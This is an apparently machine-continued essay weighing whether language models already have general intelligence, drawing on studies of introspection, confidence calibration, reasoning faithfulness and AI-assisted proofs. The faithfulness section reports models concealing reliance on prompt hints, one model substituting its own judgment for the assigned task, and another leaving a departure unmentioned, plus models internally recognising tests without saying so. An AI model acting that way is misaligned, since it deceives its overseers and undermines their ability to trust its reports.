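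Models often fail to report a change that leaves a trace in their activations. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight small models whether their computation had been altered. Across random pairs of one altered and one unaltered run, they rated the altered run as more suspicious 50.07% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Yet a classifier could recognise the alterations from the activations of two of the models, with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. Size can't fully explain the failure, since Zou's models are no larger than some of Ferrara's. The kind of change and the wording of the question must matter too.

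*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar gap for an injected "pain state" that changed how a model behaved. Researchers could train the model to name the state without error, but without this training it reported the state hardly more often than in matched controls. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that an injection made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "yes" regardless of the question. A yes-or-no test can therefore make a small model appear to introspect when it does not.

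#### Private and public evidence

Philosophers use "privileged access" to mean knowing your own state without observing your behavior, as when you know you are hungry without watching yourself eat. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) applies this idea to a model's ability to estimate its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. A different model that reads the same text estimates the temperature equally well, so this apparent introspection may only be an inference from the text.

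Other results favour privileged access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that models can sometimes state rules they learned in training, even when the training data never spelled them out. A review of the evidence, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

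### Whether models know what they know

The most useful kind of self-knowledge is probably knowing when one is likely to be wrong. A doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis orders another test, but a doctor who is wrongly 99% sure does not.

To measure this, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that hardly anybody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The measure is the Brier score, the average over all questions of:

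(*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A stated probability of 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% confidence to every answer.

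Gemini Pro and the volunteer tied for the best Brier score, but that score also rewards getting more answers right. Someone who gets a share *a* of the questions right and always states *a* as their confidence scores *a* × (1 − *a*). Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so that strategy would have scored 0.143, and its actual score was 28% lower. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, which gives 0.208, and scored about half that. By this calculation, the volunteer was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while Gemini got more answers right. One volunteer is a small sample, but the tie doesn't show that Gemini's self-knowledge equals a person's.

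The same arithmetic makes one of the study's findings less alarming. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%. But a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence would score 0.24, so a score above 0.1875 doesn't prove that a model misjudges its own accuracy.

Newer models seem to have better self-knowledge in at least one respect. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the predictions of recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models matched their stated confidence better than those of earlier generations. Within the GPT-5 family, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found the worst Brier score at the lowest reasoning effort (0.141, against 0.117 and 0.121 at the higher settings).

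A model could still be well calibrated without looking inward, by judging how hard each question looks. Anyone who reads the kiosk question, for example, can see that the answer will be a guess. Ferrara does report one hint that an internal change can affect a model's stated confidence. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial whether or not its activations had changed, but it stated lower confidence when they had.

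### Whether written reasoning gives the real grounds

Researchers can test whether a reasoning model's intermediate steps show how it reached its answer. They put a hint in the prompt and compare the answers with and without it. If the hint changes the answer, an accurate account should mention the hint. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models used such hints, but that only a minority of their reasoning texts mentioned them.

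Some of the accounts that models give of their own reasoning are incomplete, and others are misleading. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines tasks in which models should have stuck to a source document but often didn't. In 65.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet's reasoning text contained an argument that the source was misinformation, and the model then departed from it. That text may well give the real reason for the departure, but Claude still replaced the task it had been given. When GPT-4o departed from the source, its reasoning text usually covered the document's structure without mentioning the departure, so a reader of that text would not find out about it. DeepSeek-V3 mostly stayed faithful to the source. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both date from 2024, so these rates may not hold for today's models.

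A model's written reasoning may not be a complete record, since models also reason without writing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered immediately. Inside the model, they found the intermediate results 21 and 42, then the answer 49, in successively later layers. They also found internal signs that a model had recognised a situation as a test, even though its output didn't mention this.

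The written steps are still useful. A model that writes down 42 can use it later, and a reader can check it. But a fluent explanation of an answer is weak evidence that the model knows why it gave that answer. The same is true of people, who often invent plausible reasons for what they did. Ferrara cites experiments in which people failed to notice that someone had swapped the outcome of their choice.

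### From reflection to generality

According to the argument that reflection is a sign of general intelligence, general thinkers monitor their own thinking and the best models do too, so the best models are general thinkers.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the claim that all general thinkers monitor themselves. It requires the much stronger claim that only general thinkers do. One of Ferrara's models is a counterexample, at least if reporting internal changes counts as monitoring. After training for that one task, it correctly classified 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs, and none of the alterations had appeared in its training. Learning this task is no reason to call the model more generally intelligent.

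Self-monitoring could still be necessary for general intelligence, in which case its absence would count against a model, but this depends on what the model has to monitor. Knowing the true causes of one's own thoughts can't be necessary for human-level intelligence, because people are so bad at it. It is much harder to do without the ability to notice that an approach has failed or that one needs help, and Morris and colleagues include knowing when to ask for help in their definition of AGI. A test suite or a harness can detect some of these problems for the model. A system that relies on such aids can do a lot of work, but somebody has to build them for each new kind of task.

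A more careful defender would say only that monitoring makes generality more likely. How much more likely depends on how often a narrow system would show the same behaviour. Sentences like "wait, I made a mistake" are almost no evidence of generality, since narrow systems write them too. But suppose that 90% of general systems and 60% of narrow ones would give well-calibrated confidence (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is then 90/60, or 1.5, and someone who put the chance of generality at 50% should raise it to 60% after seeing well-calibrated confidence.

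The injection experiments are good evidence against the view that models' reports about themselves are only a learned style of writing. When the text is identical and only the activations differ, a habit of writing can't explain why the model's answer changes between yes and no. A learned style is still a plausible explanation for most of what models write about themselves, including the vivid details in otherwise successful reports.

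Models also probably don't have a single self-monitoring ability that works in every subject. Gemini Flash-Lite was badly overconfident about spatial problems and slightly underconfident about unknowable facts. Detecting an injection and naming it depend on different components, and self-correction helped with logic puzzles but not with Codenames clues. Self-monitoring looks more like a collection of separate skills, each of which needs its own test. These studies also include no injection results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so even the claim that the best current models introspect is extrapolated from older ones.

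#### The case for a shared mechanism

The best defence of the argument is that every field requires monitoring, which means keeping a goal in mind, planning several steps ahead and noticing when something has gone wrong. A system that had learned to do this in a form it could apply to any subject would have a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. On this view, a model's reports about itself matter because they draw on the same mechanisms as its flexible reasoning.

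Gurnee and colleagues offer the strongest support for this. They looked for the concepts that a Claude model could put into words at a given moment, and found that these account for less than a tenth of the variation in its activations. Changing this small part changed both what the model reported and how it reasoned. The model answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but 6 when the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent, so several operations used the same pattern. The model also used these patterns to plan. When the researchers replaced "fight", the planned last word of a rhyming couplet, with "light", the word before it changed too, from "coming fight" to "morning light".

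This suggests that what a model can report and what it can reason with flexibly are closely connected, as they seem to be in people. That connection is some evidence for premise 3, the carry-over from people to models. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see close similarities to a theory of conscious access in the brain. However, introspection in Lindsey's sense does not settle whether a model is conscious.

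The connection is weaker than the defence needs, however. Across 16 such operations, swapping a concept at normal strength produced the matching answer in only 76 of 192 trials. The one test of error detection did not fit the pattern at all. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage containing a French sentence and replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French, but it still detected that the language changed partway through. It apparently detected the change using processes outside the part it could report on. A foreign sentence is easy to detect, and finding a flaw in a proof may work differently.

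Researchers could test for generality more directly by training a model to monitor its work in one subject, such as mathematics, and then measuring whether it also became better at noticing mistakes in diagnoses, contracts and travel plans. If it did, and a model that had only practised more mathematics did not, self-monitoring would be a good sign of generality. If it improved only in mathematics, self-monitoring would be another narrow skill.

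## The argument that current models are already general

The people who argue most carefully that general intelligence has already arrived don't rest their case on exams or on reflection. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, conceded that models could pass medical exams without being qualified to work as doctors, because developers often tune a model to the kinds of question on the test. (Peter Norvig is a computer scientist at Stanford.)

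Agüera y Arcas and Norvig base their argument on the breadth of what language models can do. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, could only diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatments. Language models cover almost any topic people have written about, do many kinds of task, work in dozens of languages, and can process images and sound as well as text. They can also do tasks that a user has only just described. For example, a user can define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and ask for some, even though no developer planned for that request. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider this ability to do new tasks the decisive change, and compare the models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable but could run any program.

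Their boldest claim is that models are competent at nearly any information task that people can do and can pose in words, provided it has "quantifiable performance". The last condition excludes a lot, such as taste, tact and deciding what is worth doing.

### The case, premise by premise

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego made a fuller case in a comment for the journal Nature. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, concluded that today's language models are "AGI of a high degree". Their argument runs roughly like this:

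- General intelligence means competence in many fields, with more than superficial performance in each.
- It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability.
- People credit one another with it on the basis of behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
- The best models provide at least as much evidence of this kind as an ordinary person does.
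- It is unfair to demand more of a machine than of a person.

For the fourth point, they sort the evidence into three levels, which Johnson describes in an article for their university. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal olympiad performance and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which general intelligence can't require because few people ever achieve it. They hold that models have reached the first two levels. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, sums up the conclusion: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

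The second premise answers many weak objections. A physicist who can't read music or draft a contract still has general intelligence. But people differ much less in basic skills, such as remembering yesterday's work, than they do in specialised ones, where the differences are enormous. The same reasoning therefore doesn't apply to a model that lacks a basic skill.

Chen's "insofar" also makes the claim conditional on humans having general intelligence. Goldfeder (2026) argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that the Nature comment sets aside the view that nobody, including people, has general intelligence. If that view is right, Chen's sentence can still be true, but it doesn't show that models have general intelligence.

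#### Whether equal treatment means equal evidence

The sharpest reply was to the premise about behaviour. It came from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who was responding to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the comment on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. He imagines a giant table that lists a good reply to every possible conversation. A machine that only looked up its answers there could behave exactly like a person, but nobody would call it intelligent.

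A table of every sensible 100-word conversation could not exist. If just ten words could sensibly come next at each point, it would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows this, and replies that the example was about the concept of intelligence. He is right that good behaviour alone can't define intelligence. But Chen and his co-authors present their conclusion as the best explanation of what the models do, and an impossible table can't be a rival explanation. Maudlin adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system can behave this well and still fit inside the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

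His other argument is harder to answer. When a person gives a good answer, part of our evidence is knowing that a human brain produced it. Someone who knows that a shop also sells realistic plastic fruit should look more closely before deciding that an apple grew on a tree. Treating a machine differently can be a sensible use of this background knowledge rather than prejudice.

Chen and his co-authors observe that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models provide. That is true, but a few abilities are good evidence of others only if those abilities tend to go together. We know how abilities go together in people. Premise 3 is that they do so in models too, and the mixed results in medicine and coding show that this is unsafe to assume. A fair comparison holds people and machines to the same standard, but it may take more evidence to show that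 a machine meets it.

#### The reply in Nature

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, expands on a reply that Nature published as *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. They argue that the comment redefines AGI. They read the older definitions, such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's from 2007, as requiring reliable success across a broad range of environments, including new ones, rather than high scores on a set of tests.

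They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason flexibly. The example is a strong objection to relying on a single test. It is a weaker objection to relying on a large collection of tests, because the pigeons showed only one skill, while language models can also do unrelated tasks such as writing software.

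The comment's weakest evidence is the Turing test, or imitation game. Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the real people. Since a machine can't be more human than a person, the test must partly measure how well a participant caters to the judges' expectations. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a similar point about Eugene Goostman, an older chatbot that fooled judges with conversational tricks.

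Their economic evidence is weak too. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but productivity also depends on how fast companies reorganise, and the estimate predates current models.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already suggested sorting such criticisms into two kinds. Some critics say that a system of this design will fail a certain test, which anyone can check. Others say that even a system that passes must also have the right design. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject the second kind and think a test should be improved if passing it isn't enough. This seems right about capabilities, but how a system works is still useful evidence of how it will do on tests that nobody has run yet.

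### Learning, data and bodies

Critics object that a model's parameters are the same after a week of hard work as before it. Defenders reply that models learn within a conversation. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games this way, and models can use notes to carry some of what they learn into the next session. In the discussion at Daily Nous, David Duffy compares the models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have trouble forming new memories. He doesn't think the condition deprives them of general intelligence.

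The comparison shows that a person can have general intelligence without lasting memory. But these patients usually need a lot of help, and few employers would give them a job that changes every month. To measure how far notes can replace lasting memory, a company could give an agent and a new employee the same job for six months and compare how much each improves.

Another objection is that language models need too much training data. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than us and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. No person meets that standard either, so the complaint about unfair demands applies here too. Under a milder standard, a machine would only have to learn about as efficiently as a child, and language models clearly don't do that in training.

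Chen and his co-authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a single year. They add that billions of years of evolution gave people a kind of "pre-training" before they were born.

The chess reply works only if intelligence is the skill someone ends up with. Under Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent, and the speed will matter as soon as both take up a game with few records to study. The reply about evolution is better, but a child inherits only what fits in the genome, which has about three billion letters of at most two bits each, or less than a gigabyte. Evolution may have encoded very useful habits of learning there, but the training text for a frontier model is still thousands of times larger.

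Elisa Freschi, another philosopher, argues at Daily Nous that the gap shows a difference in kind, because a baby recognises a pattern while a model relies on sheer quantity. The gap is some evidence for this, but the unfamiliar puzzle games count against it. A model that learns new rules within a few hundred moves isn't relying on quantity at that point, even if it did during training.

In response to the objection that language models lack a body, the Nature comment gives the examples of Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and a speech synthesiser, and a disembodied alien that talks to us by radio. Johnson adds that nobody thinks less of human intelligence because people can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.

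Hawking is a poor example because, as Will Conner objects at Daily Nous, he was a living person with goals of his own and had spent his early life walking around. Conner thinks the serious version of the objection is about feedback, since a generally intelligent system has to act, see what happens and adapt. A coding agent already does this when it runs a program and reads the error message, so the requirement doesn't obviously call for a physical body.

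Daniel Story noticed an inconsistency in the comment. It defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics mention tasks that involve moving around, it calls this anthropocentric bias, even though its own definition uses humans as the standard. Limiting the definition to tasks that don't need a body, as Morris and colleagues do, could fix this. It would still be unclear whether learning mostly from text leaves a model bad at spatial reasoning, which animals manage without language.

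### Whether models only recombine what they have read

When Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote, models had solved only some fairly obscure problems from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They attributed these solutions to quickly searching and recombining known techniques, a view they trace to the mathematician Terence Tao. A much harder test came in the autumn of 2026.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* above 1 is this endless sum:

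ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. According to the hypothesis, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2, apart from a known set of exceptions. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow their expected frequency.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed, that a second, independently written checker agreed, and that the proof relies only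 on Lean's three standard axioms.

Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger grids have far more terms, but a well-known shortcut keeps the work for the determinant manageable. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. A proof of this has to rule out even methods that nobody has thought of, so trying out known methods could never be enough.

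#### Three meanings of "recombine"

If "recombine" means to retrieve, these results refute the objection. Nobody had published either proof, so no model could have copied one.

If recombining means putting known results together in a new way, the description is partly right. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who observed that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. But the word "only" ignores how hard it is to choose which results to combine. With 10,000 known theorems, there are about 10⁴⁰ ways to pick ten in order, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need more than 10²³ years, so something has to guide the choice. Mathematicians also build on published theorems. Williams recounts that Tao had said in March that a proof of the hypothesis would almost certainly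 take either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. Mathematicians admire such connections as original, even though making them is a form of recombination.

The last meaning is that models never produce a new concept. The evidence on this is suggestive but incomplete. Alpöge says he supplied the plan to carry over two ideas from a simpler setting, and Claude then made dozens of surprising suggestions. His one example concerns a device in an older proof that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Earlier ideas had led him and Claude to imitate the device with a chain of operations, and Claude suggested the chain's length. Alpöge expects that suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, but a surprising length isn't necessarily a new concept. He is also both a co-discoverer and an Anthropic employee.

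Other mathematicians can't yet say which ideas in the proof are new, because hardly anyone can read it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three recent results by how well people understand them and puts this one last. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the proof to 13 statements in classical terms but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

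#### How much the results prove

Companies publish their successes, so a list of solved problems could include only those that happened to suit AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who replies that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance more often than any other problem. The proof also came as a surprise, since Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted one might arrive in 2050.

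Claude had a human partner, however. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between the months Alpöge spent guiding Claude and OpenAI's October release of several hundred results, most of which came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do without an expert's help, but worse evidence of novelty. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complains that OpenAI's papers don't properly attribute ideas and that some contain errors serious enough for a retraction. An outsider may be unable to tell which steps in the papers are new, though some papers written by people have the same fault.

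The results also come from a field with exceptionally good feedback. Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test". Williams considers the possibility that this skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The autumn 2026 results therefore count against the view that models can't be original, but they provide little evidence about originality on tasks without such feedback.

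### Crediting one system with another's results

Euronews' headline about the Riemann proof, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), credited AI, while Williams's credited an Anthropic mathematician and Mowshowitz's credited both. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage thinks that skill in using AI and access to better models and more computing power surely both contributed to Alpöge's success, but doesn't know how much each contributed.

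An earlier attempt doesn't settle the matter either. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when someone asked it to, but had found a way to show that at least 67.2% of the zeros in question lie where they should. By November, Alpöge and Claude had the whole proof. Alpöge's contribution may explain the difference, or the model may have improved in between.

"Claude" is also the name of a family of models. TechSpot reports that the August result came from an unreleased research version. OpenAI's first Navier–Stokes proof likewise came from an internal model stronger than Astra. The medical studies mostly used older models, and the best puzzle-game scores belong to Astra and its successor. A list of all these achievements therefore combines the results of different models from across the industry.

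This matters because the abilities of several systems, added together, don't show that any one of them is general. Suppose a company has five models, each expert in two of ten fields and useless in the other eight. Together they cover all ten fields, but each model covers only two. We judge people the same way, and don't credit a surgeon with the skills of the hospital's accountants. Chen and his co-authors ask for equal treatment and judge people as individuals, so they should judge each model individually too.

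A defender could answer that the company may connect its five models and sell them as one product. That reply is fair if the product selects the model for each request, but if the user has to choose, part of the breadth comes from the user.

A shared family name is still some evidence that two models have similar abilities. Models from one company have similar training, and a public version may be able to do what an internal one could do a few months earlier. But models with almost equal scores on common coding tests performed very differently when coding in unfamiliar languages, so it would be risky to assume that a public Claude has every ability of an internal one. Anthropic or OpenAI could settle this by naming the exact version behind each result and testing that version on the medical, coding and office tasks as well.

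These proofs are mainly relevant to the objection that models lack originality. The argument that current models are already general doesn't depend on them. No person managed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, so proving it can't be a requirement for human-level intelligence.

### Initiative

Ben Goertzel complained that Astra does only what he could do himself, without a creative spark. In mathematics, this is no longer true of AI in general, since Goertzel could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis. But he was describing one released model and his own uses of it. Part of his complaint may also concern initiative, which the proof doesn't necessarily show, because Alpöge chose the problem.

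Chen and his co-authors admit that today's models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually wait for a user to start them, but they deny that intelligence requires such independence. They imagine an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked, and they would still call it intelligent. Conner thinks this argument is much too quick. He finds it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly, and says that showing something is intelligent doesn't show that it is *generally* intelligent.

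The dispute is easier to settle if we distinguish choosing a goal from working out what to do in pursuit of it. Agents now often do the latter. In August, according to Anthropic, Claude turned a failed attempt into a different result, offered to write it up, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. An employee who did this would get credit for initiative, even though someone else had set the task.

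Models look weaker when they have to notice faults themselves, as with Mollick's literature course. This is a practical failing whatever one thinks of the Oracle, because much of a manager's or doctor's job is noticing problems that nobody has mentioned.

### Strange failures

Language models sometimes fail where no competent person would, for example by writing the right medical order in a note but never placing it. The Nature comment compares invented facts to human false memories, biases and illusions, and concludes that such errors don't rule out general intelligence. People do make errors too, but Freschi replies that the models' errors are of a different type. Another commenter at Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor can say roughly which questions lie outside their expertise.

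Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment on that last point, in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models usually gave a confident verdict. The study came out in 2025, and newer models state their confidence more accurately, so this difference has probably shrunk.

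Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the assumption that intelligence lies on a single line from low to high. They expect AI to have a "strange intelligence", with uneven abilities in a pattern unlike any person's. On this view, one silly error doesn't show that a model understands nothing. The same error might be a sign of widespread confusion in a person, but a model that makes it may still be excellent at closely related tasks.

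If strange failures are weak evidence about a model's other abilities, then so are impressive successes, and the models' defenders lose some of their evidence along with the critics. Showing that a model is general therefore requires testing many abilities directly, and *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that the available benchmarks don't cover everything general intelligence depends on.

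### Facts and the word "general"

*Turing cycles* (2026), another reply to the Nature comment, objects more to the comment's question than to its argument, and says the comment shifts from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. A reply in Tech Policy Press defines intelligence as an inner state that raises and resolves doubt, which good output alone could not establish. Someone who accepts this definition could agree with the San Diego researchers on every test result and still disagree about whether models are intelligent.

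A good way to tell whether a disagreement is about facts or about the meaning of words is to ask whether it would remain if everyone had complete test results. Most of the objections involve both kinds of disagreement.

| Objection | What tests could settle | What depends on the definition |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting learning | Whether notes let an agent improve at a job over months | Whether a system with fixed parameters can count as general |
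| Too much data | How quickly a trained model picks up a new subject | Whether intelligence means skill or speed of learning |
| No body | Whether models reason badly about space and movement | Whether physical tasks count |
| Only recombination | Whether models introduce concepts that mathematicians adopt | Whether new combinations count as original |
| No initiative | How often an agent notices problems nobody mentioned | Whether a system must choose its own goals |
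| Strange failures | How common and how predictable they are | How many basic gaps a general system may have |

The objection about data is almost entirely about how to define "general", since nobody disputes that models read far more than children do. The objection about strange failures is mostly a factual question of how common they are, and people who need to know, such as a hospital choosing an agent, can find out without defining "general".
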